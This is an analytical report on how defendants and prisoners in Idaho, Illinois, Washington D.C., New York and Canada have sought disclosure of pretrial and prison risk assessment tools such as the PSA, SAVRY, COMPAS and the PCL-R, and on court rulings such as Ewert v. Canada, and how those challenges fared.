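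Bannock County (2022), in eastern Idaho, announced that it would use the PSA from January 2023. According to its announcement, a person who missed court "more than two times" in the past two years gets four points. The PSA's published rules give four points for two or more. The announcement may just be loosely worded, but if the county's software followed it, everyone with exactly two recent missed dates would get too low a score. A lawyer could check by asking for one client's calculation under section 19-1910. The county also raises the risk by one level for anyone with a history of violence, and its pretrial director worked out with the prosecutor's office which offenses count as violent. That definition is not in the PSA's national point tables.

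### Idaho after July 2019

Three general web searches found no court opinion, records request, audit or correction that used the law after it took effect. The searches did not include a case-law database, and a request that a county answered without dispute would leave little public record, so people may have used the law without anyone reporting it. It is unclear whether Ekstrand ever received the data.

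Idaho later tightened its rules through the courts. In November 2024, an Idaho Supreme Court order, *In Re* (2024), limited judges to tools the court has approved, starting on January 1, 2025. It approved two, Virginia's tool and the PSA, and did not mention Ada County's adaptation. Judges may keep considering an approved tool only if it is validated locally within five years and every five years after that. A county could therefore wait until the end of 2029 for its first local test. The justices did not say whether the test must compare racial groups.

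The order cites a recommendation from a committee on misdemeanor sentencing and does not mention section 19-1910. Nothing in it suggests that an outsider's inspection prompted the change. Two years before the order, Bannock County planned to collect 18 months of data for a local validation. Under the amended *Idaho Criminal Rule 46. Bail or Release on Own Recognizance*, the result of an approved tool is one of eleven factors that a judge may consider, so even a corrected score might not change the judge's decision.

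### Illinois: a right to challenge the tool itself

Illinois abolished money bail on September 18, 2023, when the Pretrial Fairness Act took effect. According to *Changing Landscapes* (Segal, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), a judge can now jail a person before trial only if the charge is on a list of eligible offenses and the prosecutor files a petition. The prosecutor must then show by clear and convincing evidence that there is strong proof of the offense, that the person is dangerous or likely to flee, and that no conditions of release could reduce the risk enough.

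Section 110-5 of Illinois's criminal procedure code, *Determining the amount of bail and conditions of release*, lets courts use a "regularly validated" risk assessment tool to help choose conditions of release. If a court uses one, the defendant's lawyer must receive the information and the scoring system behind the result. The defendant may challenge the tool's validity and present evidence. The section also requires the court to appoint a lawyer before the first appearance, early enough for a meaningful conversation, and allows both sides to appeal the conditions.

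Section 110-6.4, the Illinois General Assembly's *Statewide risk-assessment tool*, allows the state Supreme Court to establish a statewide tool. It defines a risk assessment tool as an empirically validated instrument that "demonstrates reduced instances" of missed court dates or prevents future crime. Read literally, that is a demanding standard, because a tool can have a good AUC without getting anyone to come to court. A defender could therefore challenge a tool by arguing that a good AUC isn't enough.

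The right may not cover the most serious decision, whether to release the person at all, because Section 110-5 ties the use of a tool to conditions of release. A defendant facing detention may have to argue that the right extends to that hearing, although the sentence about validity refers to any tool "used by the court." The law also doesn't define "regularly."

### What defendants appealed about

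In the ten years before the Act, Illinois defendants filed 171 appeals over bond. In the first three months after it, the appeal courts received 1,899 appeals over release and detention, according to Chief Justice Theis and Doherty, the appeal judge who led a task force on the backlog. In four of the state's five appeal districts, these cases grew to about three-quarters of all criminal appeals. If defendants had serious complaints about the tools, one would expect to see them in these appeals.

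Many of those appeals tested little, though, because at least half the time no lawyer filed a written argument and the court had only a sparse notice to work from. In April 2024 the state Supreme Court changed the rules so that a lawyer must first ask the trial judge for relief, and the appeal can cover only the issues in that request. A challenge to a tool therefore has to start in the trial court, with enough detail for an appeal court to review. The new rules also dropped the 14-day deadline for appeals, which gives a defender more time to gather evidence while the client waits in jail.

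The Illinois Office of the State Appellate Defender's *Bail*, a digest of decisions for defense lawyers, sorts rulings under the Act by subject, such as proof of the offense, threat to safety, flight risk and conditions of release. It has no heading for risk assessment tools. The first nineteen decisions it summarizes under the Act concern issues such as which offenses allow detention, whether prosecutors filed on time and whether a person can earn good-behavior credit. None involves a challenge to a tool's validity. This count is incomplete, because a ruling on such a challenge could appear under another heading, and the digest doesn't cover arguments that never reached an appeal court.

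Some of these decisions suggest how a challenge might fail. In *People v. Andres* (2024), the defendant lost a complaint about the prosecutor's petition partly because nobody had objected at the hearing. In *People v. Opas* (2025), the court refused to consider at the detention stage whether a criminal statute was constitutional, because legislators had provided no framework for deciding that question at that stage. A challenge to a tool would be stronger, because section 110-5 allows one. But the section sets out no procedure, and a trial judge might still think that a dispute over statistics doesn't belong in a short hearing.

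Nobody questioned the tool in *People v. Atterberry*, the best-known ruling that involves a score. Prosecutors accused Brandin Atterberry, 24, of using social media to entice someone he believed was a 14-year-old girl and driving to meet her. The girl was a police officer. According to WGLT's *Appeals court rules on test of pretrial release law*, Atterberry had no criminal record and scored zero on the pretrial risk assessment. Judge Jennifer Bauknecht jailed him anyway in October 2023, reasoning that pretrial staff could not verify that he was not communicating with a child and that many defendants in similar cases also had no record. She also criticized the new law at length.

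The appeal court found that the judge had abused her discretion by refusing to consider conditions such as electronic home monitoring, and it ordered a new hearing. It held that detention decisions must be individualized. A disclosure rule would not have exposed the error, which was in the judge's reasoning. Atterberry had no reason to dispute the tool, because its score was the best evidence he had.

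### Low scores in a Chicago courtroom

Segal and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale. They work with the Illinois Network for Pretrial Justice, a coalition that campaigned for the Act. In May and June 2025 the network sent more than 50 trained volunteers to watch detention hearings at Chicago's main criminal courthouse. Over 28 days the volunteers filled in 464 forms, which the researchers combined into records of 167 hearings by taking the most common answer to each question. Volunteers who watched the same hearing agreed more than 90% of the time on every question.

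Judges granted detention in 73.8% of the hearings. Cook County uses the PSA, and 30.5% of the defendants had the lowest possible score for missing court and one of the two lowest for a new arrest. Because the PSA's points are public, the researchers could infer from the scores that these people had no pending charge and no record of missing court. Judges jailed 58.7% of them and put another 21.7% on electronic monitoring. These percentages match a group of 46 people, with 27 jailed, 10 sent home with a monitor and 9 sent home without one.

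Segal and colleagues conclude that judges do not appear to take the scores into account, though they are supposed to. Both claims are a little too strong. Section 110-5 permits judges to use a tool but does not require it. The figures also show some connection between scores and decisions. Judges jailed 73.8% overall and 58.7% of the low-scoring group, so they must have jailed about 80% of everyone else. That gap may come from the scores or from the criminal records behind them, which judges see anyway.

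The sample has only 46 people, so chance could easily shift the detention rate by ten points. The volunteers saw only cases in which prosecutors had asked for detention, so the sample leaves out any low-scoring people whom prosecutors were willing to release. It also leaves out most homicide and sex offense cases, which went to other hearings. But the overall rate was similar in the county's own data, where judges granted 69% of detention requests in felony cases that did not involve domestic violence.

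About two-thirds of the hearings involved people accused of having a gun illegally but not of using it. Volunteers heard judges reason that someone who had obtained one gun could get another, and that a monitor shows where a person is but not what they are doing. The PSA does not include gun possession as a factor. A judge who treats the gun as decisive will reach the same result whether the score is right, wrong or missing, so correcting the tool would not help the defendant.

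### What a defender needs

A lawyer can check the facts behind a score with a criminal record and a few minutes with the client. To recalculate the score, the lawyer also needs the point table. The lawyer can do both before a first hearing if their office receives the report in time, and the Idaho and Illinois laws both support these checks.

A challenge to validity is much harder. Suppose a defender suspects that 20% of people at a given risk level miss court locally, half the developers' figure of 40%. To test this, the defender needs the county's records of scores and outcomes for everyone it released at that level. If the defender's office can trace only 10 such people and finds that 2 missed court, it has proved little, because a true rate of 40% would produce 2 or fewer about one time in six. With 500 people, a difference that large would be unmistakable. Someone also has to do the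 analysis and testify about it.

Illinois makes the data hard to get. The law required counties to start collecting pretrial data in July 2022, but most did not begin until September 2023, according to the Better Government Association, a Chicago watchdog group. The state court system collects the data for 71 counties, and the other 31 collect their own. A defender in McLean County is better off because *Validation of the PSA in McLean County IL* (2025) is public. It reports results by race and gender and includes a moderated regression, a standard test for differential prediction.

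Contesting a score can also keep a defendant in jail longer. A person in jail must get a trial within 90 days, as the Illinois appeal court confirmed in *People v. Brownlee* (2025), but delays that the defense causes do not count toward the limit. If a lawyer asks for a postponement to hire a statistician, the client may spend that extra time in jail for a chance to persuade the judge to discount one factor among many.

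Many clients also have a reason to want the tool to go unchallenged. A public defender who proves the PSA is unreliable weakens the argument for every client with a low score, including people like Atterberry. The lack of challenges therefore does not show that defenders trust the tools. In a survey cited in *Arguing the Algorithm* (Adler, Picard and Flood, 2020), more than 80% of public defenders said their local tool contributed to racial and ethnic disparities.

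Adler and colleagues, who worked at the Center for Court Innovation, a nonprofit that helps courts carry out reforms, propose four strategies for defenders. The first is to demand transparency about more than the final point table. They say developers should list every factor they tested, explain why they kept or dropped each one, show how they set the weights, and justify the cut-points with evidence. Idaho's first duty would cover most of this information if the developers wrote it down, but Illinois's promise of "the information and scoring system" might not.

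Second, defenders can add context that the score leaves out, such as a job, children or a medical condition. Mary Ciancimino, a deputy public defender in Hudson County, New Jersey, described a visiting judge who detained a client because of a high score. Her office had argued that the score did not reflect the client's steady job or his history, which included no earlier felony charges. The appeal court reversed the decision and sent the case to a different judge, although the defenders had not shown that anything was wrong with the formula.

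Published statistics can help with this kind of argument, and a lawyer can cite them to a judge in a sentence or two without an expert. In the data that researchers used to build the PSA, 8% of people flagged for violence were arrested for a violent crime before trial, compared with 2% of people without the flag. A prosecutor can say that the flag means four times the risk, and a defender can answer that 92% of flagged people were not arrested for a violent crime. In the PSA's highest risk group, 74% of people were not arrested again while their cases were pending.

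The third strategy is to renegotiate what Adler and colleagues call the "going rates," the outcomes that local lawyers and judges expect for a given kind of case. When a county adopts a tool, it also adopts a grid that matches each combination of score and charge to a recommendation, such as release without supervision or weekly check-ins. The recommendation for a score of 4 is a policy choice that no statistical method can determine, and lawyers are well equipped to argue about it. A defender who persuades the county to recommend release at one more score level helps everyone at that level without having to prove the tool invalid.

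The last strategy is to lobby for changes in the law. New Jersey's defenders fought to limit the charges that carry a presumption of detention, which is harder to overcome when a client has a high score. According to Ciancimino, the presumption now applies only to people facing life in prison.

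## New York and Washington, D.C.: lawyers who gained access to a tool

Lawyers in Washington, D.C., and New York had no law like Idaho's or Illinois's to cite, so they used the ordinary rules of evidence and civil procedure. They learned more about two tools, SAVRY and COMPAS, than anyone is known to have learned through Idaho's law.

### A probation deal in Washington, D.C.

In 2017 Rachel Cicurel, a public defender in Washington, represented a boy known publicly only as "D" because juvenile records are sealed. According to *Litigating Algorithms 2019 US Report* (Richardson, Schultz and Southerland, 2019), he pleaded guilty to robbery partly because he had been promised probation, and he behaved perfectly while he waited for his sentence. Then an assessment with SAVRY, the Structured Assessment of Violence Risk in Youth, put him at high risk of violence, and probation was no longer an option.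 Lyon's magazine article *To Compute, or Not to Compute* adds that prosecutors then asked for juvenile detention. The factors that counted against D included living in subsidized housing and "negative attitudes toward police."

A SAVRY evaluator rates the young person on a list of factors and then judges the overall risk to be low, moderate or high, so there is no secret formula and there are no weights to publish. D's lawyers obtained the questions and the instructions for using them, according to AI Now Institute's *Litigating Algorithms* (2018), which draws on a presentation by a lawyer from the same public defender's office. The city's juvenile justice system had used SAVRY since 2004, and nobody had challenged it until 2018.

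The lawyers then looked for the research behind the tool and found only two studies of whether it worked. One was about 20 years old, and the other was an unpublished master's thesis that had not been peer reviewed. Lyon writes that SAVRY itself came from a student's thesis, but both AI Now reports describe the thesis as a validation study. Psychologists in Canada and the Netherlands had also published peer-reviewed tests of SAVRY by 2008, and the accounts don't explain why the lawyers' count doesn't include them. Those foreign studies would not show that the ratings were accurate for children in Washington.

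The defense also objected to several factors. "Community disorganization" counts against children from high-crime neighborhoods, "parental criminality" counts against those whose parents have records, and the evaluator measured past offending by the number of police contacts. All three depend partly on where police patrol and whom they stop. This could plausibly bias the ratings by race, but neither AI Now report includes figures comparing SAVRY ratings of Black and white children who behaved alike.

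### A ruling for one boy

D's lawyers asked the judge to exclude the assessment under *Daubert*, the US Supreme Court's test for scientific evidence. Under that test, the side offering the evidence must show that its method is valid and reliably applied. This helped D a great deal, because D's lawyers could win if the government failed to show that its tool worked. Eric Loomis, by contrast, had to persuade the Wisconsin justices that secrecy had made his sentence unfair.

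The judge agreed and refused to use SAVRY in D's case. He declined to extend the ruling to other children because he knew of no other successful challenge to the tool. Lyon presumes that D then got his probation, but neither AI Now report gives his sentence.

The ruling didn't bind other judges and had little effect on them. Judges in Washington rotate through the juvenile court, and by September 2019 the judge in D's case had moved on. Richardson and colleagues report that his successors were ordering SAVRY assessments over the defense's objections, reasoning that they had the same underlying information as the evaluator and could give the result "appropriate weight." But while a judge can use the evaluator's file to check whether a boy's father has a criminal record, nothing in the file shows whether a high rating predicts violence, which is the objection they needed to answer.

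### Glenn Rodríguez's disputed answer

New York's parole commissioners must consider a person's COMPAS scores, so a mistake in the questionnaire can affect when someone leaves prison. In 2016 the state's parole board denied parole to Glenn Rodríguez, who had a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation and a high COMPAS score. Rebecca Wexler, a legal scholar, described his case in the *New York Times* in June 2017.

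Rodríguez found one answer on his form that he said was wrong. A staff member had marked him as appearing to have notable disciplinary problems. Because Northpointe keeps the weights secret, he could not show how much that answer had raised his score or get anyone to correct it.

Rodríguez went back to the board in 2017 with the same score, argued for release despite it, and left prison that May. Wexler argued that Rodríguez might have gone home much earlier if he could have contested the score. That is possible, but the board also turned down many people with low scores.

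### Flores v. Stanford

Carlos Flores was one of them. In January 1981, when he was 17, he took part in a bar robbery in which an accomplice shot and killed an off-duty police officer. A judge sentenced him to 21 years to life. In October 2017 the board denied him parole for the tenth time. By then he had served 37 years, earned a college degree and received the lowest-risk COMPAS score, according to The Village Voice's *Juvenile Offenders in New York Find Parole a Distant Hope* (2018).

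In March 2018 Flores and another prisoner, Lawrence Bartley, sued the commissioners in federal court. They sought to represent everyone in New York serving a life sentence with the possibility of parole for a crime committed before age 18. Their lawyers' *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (Ryan, Kohler-Hausmann and Gilbert, 2022) put the group at about 630 people, based on a 2016 count.

The plaintiffs' main claim was that the board kept denying parole because of the original crime, although the US Supreme Court requires a meaningful chance of release for people who have matured and reformed. They also suspected that COMPAS counted youth against them, and objected that the commissioners relied on it without knowing whether it did. One plaintiff, L'Mani Delima, was convicted at 13. At 26 he had a high score for violent felonies, and the board had denied him parole three times.

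Northpointe was not a party to the suit, but the plaintiffs could still demand evidence from it. The first documents it produced confirmed that age was an input but did not show how much weight it had. In February 2021 the court ordered the company to produce data and models that Loomis had never seen. These were the norm group data, which Northpointe also uses to build its models, and the regression models behind its scales for general and violent reoffending.

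The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Flores v. Stanford* (2021) describes the protective orders that covered the material:

- Only eight named lawyers, counting both sides, could see it.
- They could not show it to the prisoners or the commissioners, or discuss it with them.
- An expert could see it only if Northpointe agreed in writing or the court overruled its objection.
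- Nobody could file the contents publicly or use them outside the lawsuit, and the lawyers had to return or destroy everything at the end.

The second condition kept the weights from the commissioners who had to consider the scores, even though the state's lawyers could learn how COMPAS treats age.

Northpointe then objected to the plaintiffs' expert, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. Rudin had argued in print that simple public models predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, and had said in a lecture that the company should be put out of business. Northpointe told the court that giving her access would threaten its "very existence."

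Magistrate Judge Judith McCarthy ruled against Northpointe in September 2021. She found Rudin's comments troubling, but noted that Rudin had never worked for a competitor and had sworn to obey the orders. McCarthy did not consider a low opinion of COMPAS to be evidence that Rudin would break them. She also accepted that the plaintiffs' lawyers needed an expert to understand the material, and noted that any harm to Northpointe would be financial and would not affect public safety.

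### What the expert could do with paper copies

Rudin had offered to keep the files on a password-protected computer and delete them after the case. Judge McCarthy instead ordered Northpointe to produce them on paper, and barred Rudin from copying, scanning or "manipulating" them and from using what she learned in other work.

A regression model can be informative even on paper. Anyone who read the point table for Dana's county would see that being 22 or younger adds 2 points. Rudin could likewise look up the weight that COMPAS gives to age and work out sample scores by hand. She could also check the weights of factors that tend to go with youth, such as age at first offense, which the plaintiffs suspected of raising their scores too.

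Testing whether those weights are accurate for people who went to prison as children is much harder. It would mean finding such people in the norm group, calculating their scores and comparing the predictions with what they later did. With thousands of records, that requires a computer, and the ban on manipulating the material seems to rule it out. The order probably let Rudin see how much youth counted in the score, but not test whether it should count that much.

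Limited access can still help a legal case. AI Now describes a suit by Houston teachers over software that rated their performance. The vendor let the teachers' expert review the software only under extreme constraints, and the expert concluded that it was impossible to interpret. That conclusion strengthened the teachers' claim that the school district had denied them a fair chance to check their ratings, and the suit ultimately succeeded.

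Nobody has published what Rudin found, if she found anything. Ryan and colleagues still called COMPAS a "black box" in the new complaint they filed eight months after McCarthy's ruling. They alleged "on information and belief" that it sometimes treats youth as an aggravating factor. Lawyers use that phrase for things they suspect but have not yet proved. Ryan and colleagues may have had no results, or the protective order may have stopped them from putting their results in a public document.

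This secrecy would also have limited the order's value to someone like Rodríguez. If he had been a plaintiff, his lawyers could have looked for the weight the tool gave his disputed answer, but they could not have told him that weight.

### Whether the formula mattered to the board

Northpointe argued that its formula was barely relevant, because every plaintiff named in the suit at the time except Delima had favorable scores when the board denied parole. McCarthy rejected this as a reason to withhold the material, but the favorable scores suggest that correcting COMPAS would not have freed most of the plaintiffs. When the board denied Bartley parole in September 2017, the panel praised his "overall low COMPAS score" but concluded that he would probably break the law again.

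A high score could do more damage with commissioners who had not seen the full file. The board's chairwoman, Tina Stanford, testified that only the commissioner leading an interview has that file, which can run to hundreds of pages. The others on the panel, who have an equal vote, get a one-page summary, the criminal and disciplinary records, and the COMPAS report, but no letters of support or evidence of reform. A wrong score for Delima or Rodríguez would have been one of the few things those commissioners saw.

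New York has a rule that helps people with low scores. Since September 2017, a panel that denies parole despite a low COMPAS score must name the scale it is departing from and give a reason specific to that person. Flores's tenth denial came less than a month after the rule took effect. The board's appeals unit ordered a new interview in March 2018 because the panel had not explained what conduct concerned it, and he left prison that June.

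That order came two weeks before Flores sued. The board had also granted Bartley a new hearing before the suit, because the panel had failed to ask his trial lawyer for a recommendation. Both men, and two others who joined the suit, were free by the end of 2018, more than two years before the court ordered Northpointe to produce its models. The lawsuit may have pressured the board, but access to the models cannot explain the men's release.

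### Cost, time and reach

The suit has been slow. The plaintiffs needed almost three years to get the order against Northpointe and three and a half to get the material to an expert. In 2019 the trial judge, Vincent Briccetti, let the main claims continue but ruled out an injunction, so the plaintiffs could win only a declaration of their rights. In February 2023 he ordered both sides to discuss a settlement and put off deciding whether the case could cover the whole group. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Flores v. Stanford* lists the case as ongoing with no relief granted, though its account ends with the parties in mediation in May 2023.

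Few prisoners could pay for this kind of legal work. Cravath, a large corporate law firm, represented the plaintiffs alongside two outside lawyers (Cravath 2019). D's challenge took a public defender's office about a year and probably helped one boy. A law like Idaho's, if it covered parole, would in principle have entitled anyone to the COMPAS weights on request.

Litigation can do more when a court rules on the formula itself. Richardson and colleagues describe a class action over the formula Idaho used to set budgets for adults with disabilities, which the state had called a trade secret. The court ordered the state to disclose the formula, found it unconstitutionally arbitrary, and told the state to fix it and test it regularly. Under a settlement, everyone in the program received the highest amount the old formula allowed until a new one was ready. In 2019, the two sides were still arguing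 over when the state had to finish fixing it.

According to *A Realistic and Meaningful Opportunity for Release* (Bialek, 2025), suits like Flores's have had "mixed at best" results across the country, but some have led to settlements or helped bring about new laws. In 2025, New York's board proposed a rule requiring commissioners to give "great weight" to the characteristics of youth when considering people serving life for crimes committed as minors. It is unclear whether Flores's suit prompted the proposal.

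Such a rule could offset any penalty COMPAS attaches to youth, even if the formula stayed secret, but it might not protect people who are still young when they come before the board, as Delima was. The Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law (2025), which supports the proposal, asked the board to state that being young must not count against them.

New York's state courts have produced faster results in individual cases. Ryan and colleagues list four rulings from 2017 and 2018 in which judges found that the board had failed to give people serving life sentences a meaningful opportunity for release. All four people were later released, and nothing in the complaint indicates that any of them needed to see the COMPAS formula.

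## Canada: the Ewert judgment and the duty to use accurate tools

Loomis and Rodríguez wanted to know how COMPAS had produced their scores. Jeffrey Ewert, a federal prisoner in British Columbia, is Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples. He knew his scores, but spent 18 years pursuing a complaint that nobody had tested the tools on people like him. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), seven of the nine Supreme Court judges held that the Correctional Service of Canada, which runs the federal prisons, had broken a legal duty to keep its information about prisoners accurate.

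### The scores in Ewert's file

In 1984 Ewert strangled and sexually assaulted two women in separate attacks, killing one and leaving the other with brain damage. He is serving two life sentences, for murder and attempted murder. According to the Federal Court (2015), which tried his case against the prison service, his birth mother was Métis, and a white family in suburban Surrey adopted him when he was about six months old.

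He challenged five tools:

- The Hare Psychopathy Checklist–Revised (PCL-R) measures psychopathy, but psychologists also use it to predict reoffending.
- The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) and the Sex Offender Risk Appraisal Guide (SORAG) estimate the chance of a new violent or sexual offense.
- The Static-99 estimates the same chance for men with a sexual conviction, using facts that don't change.
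- The Violence Risk Scale – Sex Offender (VRS-SO) also tracks whether treatment has lowered the risk.

The PCL-R mattered most. A psychologist rates a person 0, 1 or 2 on each of 20 items. Eight items, called Factor 1, describe personality, such as superficial charm, and nine others, called Factor 2, describe past behavior, such as juvenile delinquency. Ewert scored in the 100th percentile on Factor 1 and the 51st on Factor 2 in 1995, and in the 98th and 61st in 1999. His average across the two factors was about 76 on the first test and 80 on the second, which put him above the cut-point for psychopathy. If Factor 1 doesn't work for Indigenous men, only his Factor 2 score remains, and it is about average for a prisoner. The problem would also affect the VRAG and SORAG, which give the PCL-R score more weight than any other factor.

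The scores affected Ewert for more than 20 years. In 2001 another patient in a treatment program falsely accused him of inappropriate behavior, and staff disbelieved Ewert because of his PCL-R score. The program's psychologist used the VRS-SO instead and rated his risk low to moderate. Two years later, a different psychologist reused the PCL-R scores from the 1990s and rated his risk moderate to high. Officials relied on the scores at least three times when they refused him escorted trips outside prison. Ewert waived every parole hearing, partly, he said, because his scores made a refusal likely.

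The trial judge, Justice Phelan, was skeptical of much of Ewert's testimony and thought Ewert's own behavior had contributed to some of these decisions. But the government called no warden or prison psychologist to contradict Ewert's account, and Phelan found that the scores had contributed too.

### What the experts knew

Ewert's expert, the psychologist Stephen Hart, testified that researchers had developed and validated the tools mainly on non-Indigenous people. He thought the tools probably worked differently for Indigenous prisoners, but he could not say how differently, and allowed that the bias might be tolerable or profound. Statisticians could find out by checking whether the items fit together in the same way in both groups, whether the tools measure a trait on the same scale in both, and whether the same score predicts the same outcome in both (a test for differential prediction).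 Nobody had completed any of these analyses for the five tools.

The only study of the PCL-R on Indigenous prisoners, from 2013, found that the checklist as a whole predicted reoffending but that Factor 1 did not contribute to the prediction. The government's expert, Marnie Rice, cited the study in support of the tools. She also relied on an unpublished master's thesis, the same kind of evidence that D's lawyers found had been used to support SAVRY in Washington. Rice had not disclosed that she was an author of the VRAG and SORAG manuals, and Phelan gave her testimony little weight.

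Phelan used the 2013 study selectively. He accepted Hart's criticism that its sample was too small to show that the PCL-R worked, but relied on its finding that Factor 1 did not work. Rice also conceded problems with Factor 1, which supports Phelan's conclusion, but the evidence that the tools failed for Indigenous prisoners was weaker than his judgment suggests.

### Eighteen years of complaints

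Ewert filed his first grievance in April 2000. The prison service admitted it knew of no research validating the tools for Indigenous prisoners and said it would get an outside opinion, but never did. In June 2005 it closed his grievance, telling him it was reviewing its tools. The federal courts dismissed his first challenge as premature because of that review, in 2007 and again on appeal in 2008. By the 2015 trial, there was still no evidence that the service had finished the review.

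The service could do such research. It had already studied another of its tools, the General Statistical Information on Recidivism scale, and stopped using it for Indigenous prisoners because of concerns about cultural bias.

### A duty to check

Ewert won under section 24(1) of the 1992 Corrections and Conditional Release Act, which requires the prison service to take "all reasonable steps" to make the information it uses about a prisoner as accurate as possible. The government argued that this was a duty to keep good records, and the two dissenting judges agreed. On that reading, the law would help someone like Glenn Rodríguez, who disputed one answer on his form, but not someone whose form was correct but whose score came from an untested tool.

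The majority held that a risk score is information about a prisoner like any other. The government had also argued that a statistical score cannot be accurate or inaccurate, only a stronger or weaker predictor. Justice Wagner, writing for the majority, answered that the service should then make sure the scores it uses predict strongly. He pointed out that the government itself had defended the tools as objective because researchers can validate them.

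The courts disagreed most importantly about what Ewert had to prove. In 2016 the Federal Court of Appeal overturned his trial victory because he had not shown that the tools were likely to give false results for Indigenous prisoners. He could hardly have shown this without the research that the service had failed to carry out. The Supreme Court asked instead whether the service had taken reasonable steps to check the tools. The service had known about the concern since 2000, the research was feasible, and researchers in other countries had tested some of the same tools on minorities. Yet it had tested none of the tools itself and continued to use them without any caution.

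Ewert lost his claims under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, where he did have to prove that the tools worked badly. For the liberty claim, he needed to show that using them on Indigenous prisoners had no rational connection to predicting risk, and Hart's evidence did not show this. For the equality claim, he needed evidence that they overestimated Indigenous prisoners' risk, but nobody had any. Wagner noted that an inaccurate tool might also underestimate risk and endanger the public.

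### What the declaration required

The Court issued a declaration, a formal statement that the service had breached its duty. The declaration did not cancel any decision about Ewert. To overturn a refused trip or a security rating, he would have to challenge that decision in a separate case.

At trial, Phelan had gone further by temporarily barring the service from using the scores on Ewert. He also planned to bar the tools for other Indigenous prisoners until at least one study had confirmed that they were reliable. The Supreme Court did not restore his order, because he had based it partly on the Charter claim that Ewert lost, and the justices had heard no argument on whether the breach of section 24(1) alone could support it.

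The Court said that if the service wanted to keep using the five tools, it had to research whether they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners, and that it might have to change or abandon them depending on the results. But the justices set no deadline, did not require outside researchers and let the service continue to use the tools in the meantime.

### One tool tested

Progress was slow at first. Canada's Correctional Investigator, the ombudsman for federal prisoners, recommended that the service publicly explain in 2019–2020 how it would respond to the judgment, according to Indigenous Watchdog, a website that tracks Canadian policy on Indigenous peoples. The ombudsman also wanted outside experts to test every risk tool the service used on Indigenous prisoners.

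The clearest research response came from the federal department Public Safety Canada. Its *Evaluation of Risk Assessment Tools for Indigenous Individuals* summarizes a study by Lee, Hanson and Blais of the Static-99R (a revision of the Static-99) and the related Static-2002R. They combined five samples of men with sexual convictions and measured how well the tools predicted new sexual offenses.

| | Indigenous men | White men |
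|---|---|---|
| Average Static-99R score | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| New sexual offense within 5 years | 16.2% | 11.9% |
| Static-99R: AUC over 10 years | 0.66 (375 men) | 0.72 (848 men) |
| Static-2002R: AUC over 10 years | 0.61 (101 men) | 0.72 (416 men) |

They concluded that there was now enough evidence to justify using the Static-99R with Indigenous men, mainly because its predicted reoffending rates for them were close to the actual rates. It is still less accurate at ranking Indigenous men by risk than at ranking white men, and its AUC of 0.66 for Indigenous men is below the conventional threshold of 0.70. Every man in the study had already been flagged as high-risk or high-need, so the result may not hold for others. Hanson had helped create the original Static-99, so the study was not independent.

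The Static-2002R overestimated Indigenous men's reoffending, and the researchers did not support using it for this group. They noted that the sample was small. If about 20 of the 101 men reoffended, chance could move the AUC by roughly 0.14 in either direction, so the true AUC could be as high as it was for white men or no better than guessing.

One web search found no study of the other four tools by the prison service since the judgment, but one search is not enough to show that none exists. It is also unclear whether the service has replaced any of them.

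### The Custody Rating Scale

Ewert did not challenge the Custody Rating Scale, the 12-item tool the service has used since 1991 to recommend a security level for new prisoners. It has two subscales, one for how a person is likely to adjust to prison and one for the risk to the public. Both include "street stability," which covers a person's work, schooling, family relationships and housing. The warden makes the final decision and can choose a different level.

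In May 2022, the Auditor General of Canada's *Systemic Barriers* reported that the service sent Indigenous and Black men to maximum security at twice the rate of other men. They made up 51% of the men placed there but, as these two figures imply, only about a third of the men admitted. Indigenous women went to maximum security at more than three times the rate of other women and made up almost 70% of the women placed there. A first placement has lasting effects, because people who start in minimum security are more likely to be on parole by the time they are first eligible.

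These gaps could come from bias in the scale, but also from differences in the groups' offenses and records, or from wardens overriding the scores unevenly. A good validation would help separate these explanations, but the service had not validated the scale since 2012 and had never validated it for Black prisoners. Section 24(1) covers any information the service uses, so the reasoning in *Ewert* applied to the scale as well. Four years after the judgment, the service had still not acted on it for this scale. The auditor recommended that the service review the scale with outside experts and monitor overrides more closely.

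No published figures allow a clean comparison of security levels before and after the judgment. The Supreme Court of Canada cited reports from 2012 to 2016 that Indigenous prisoners received higher classifications and that the gap with other prisoners was widening on nearly every measure. The auditor's figures come from the years after the ruling and use different measures. Indigenous adults are 4% to 5% of Canada's population and 32% to 33% of its federal prisoners, according to government data from 2024 quoted in *Indigenous offenders need a new path to justice* (Sinclair, 2026). Their share of prisoners depends heavily on policing and sentencing, so it is weak evidence about the tools.

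### A class action without a ruling on accuracy

In January 2021 two Indigenous women, Martha Kahnapace and Aileen Michel, filed a proposed class action over the scale. They relied partly on a 2019 amendment to the prison law, which requires staff to consider the historical disadvantages behind an Indigenous prisoner's situation but forbids them to raise the person's assessed risk because of those disadvantages. The women argued that the scale does what the amendment forbids, because colonization left many Indigenous people with the unstable work, family and housing histories that add points for street stability.

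The Federal Court (2023) refused to let the case proceed as a class action. It accepted that the women's claims all raised the question of whether the scale predicts accurately for Indigenous women. But it held that the answer would not settle anyone's claim, because wardens weigh the score along with many other factors. Michel herself had sometimes received a lower classification than her score recommended. In March 2025 the Federal Court of Appeal (2025) gave her one chance to rewrite the claim and apply again with the same evidence. Neither court decided whether the scale is accurate, and one search found no later ruling.

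Michel appealed only under the Charter's equality guarantee, so she did not use the statutory argument that had worked for Ewert. This may have been because she was seeking damages, and Ewert had won a declaration but no money.

### Would publication have done more?

Publishing the five formulas would not have solved Ewert's problem, which was a lack of research. A law requiring the service to publish validation results for each group would have revealed that gap, but the service had already admitted it to Ewert. He needed a rule requiring the service to do the research, and the Court read section 24(1) as such a rule. Unlike Idaho's law, section 24(1) also assigned the work to the agency that had the money and the records.

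Access to scores and outcomes can provide the evidence that Ewert's Charter claims lacked. In 2020 a *Globe and Mail* investigation found that several of the service's tools, including the Custody Rating Scale, were biased against racialized and female prisoners, according to a summary by Indigenous Watchdog. The class action followed within months. The government's experts dispute that the scale places Indigenous women in higher security than they need. Still, the investigation gave the public an estimate of bias, which 18 years of litigation over other tools had not done.

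A trial can expose things that a dataset leaves out. Hill and Wolfe, who represented the intervener Aboriginal Legal Services, emphasize in *Ewert v. Canada* how opaque the prison system is. Without the lawsuit, outsiders would probably not have learned that staff disbelieved a falsely accused man because of his psychopathy score.

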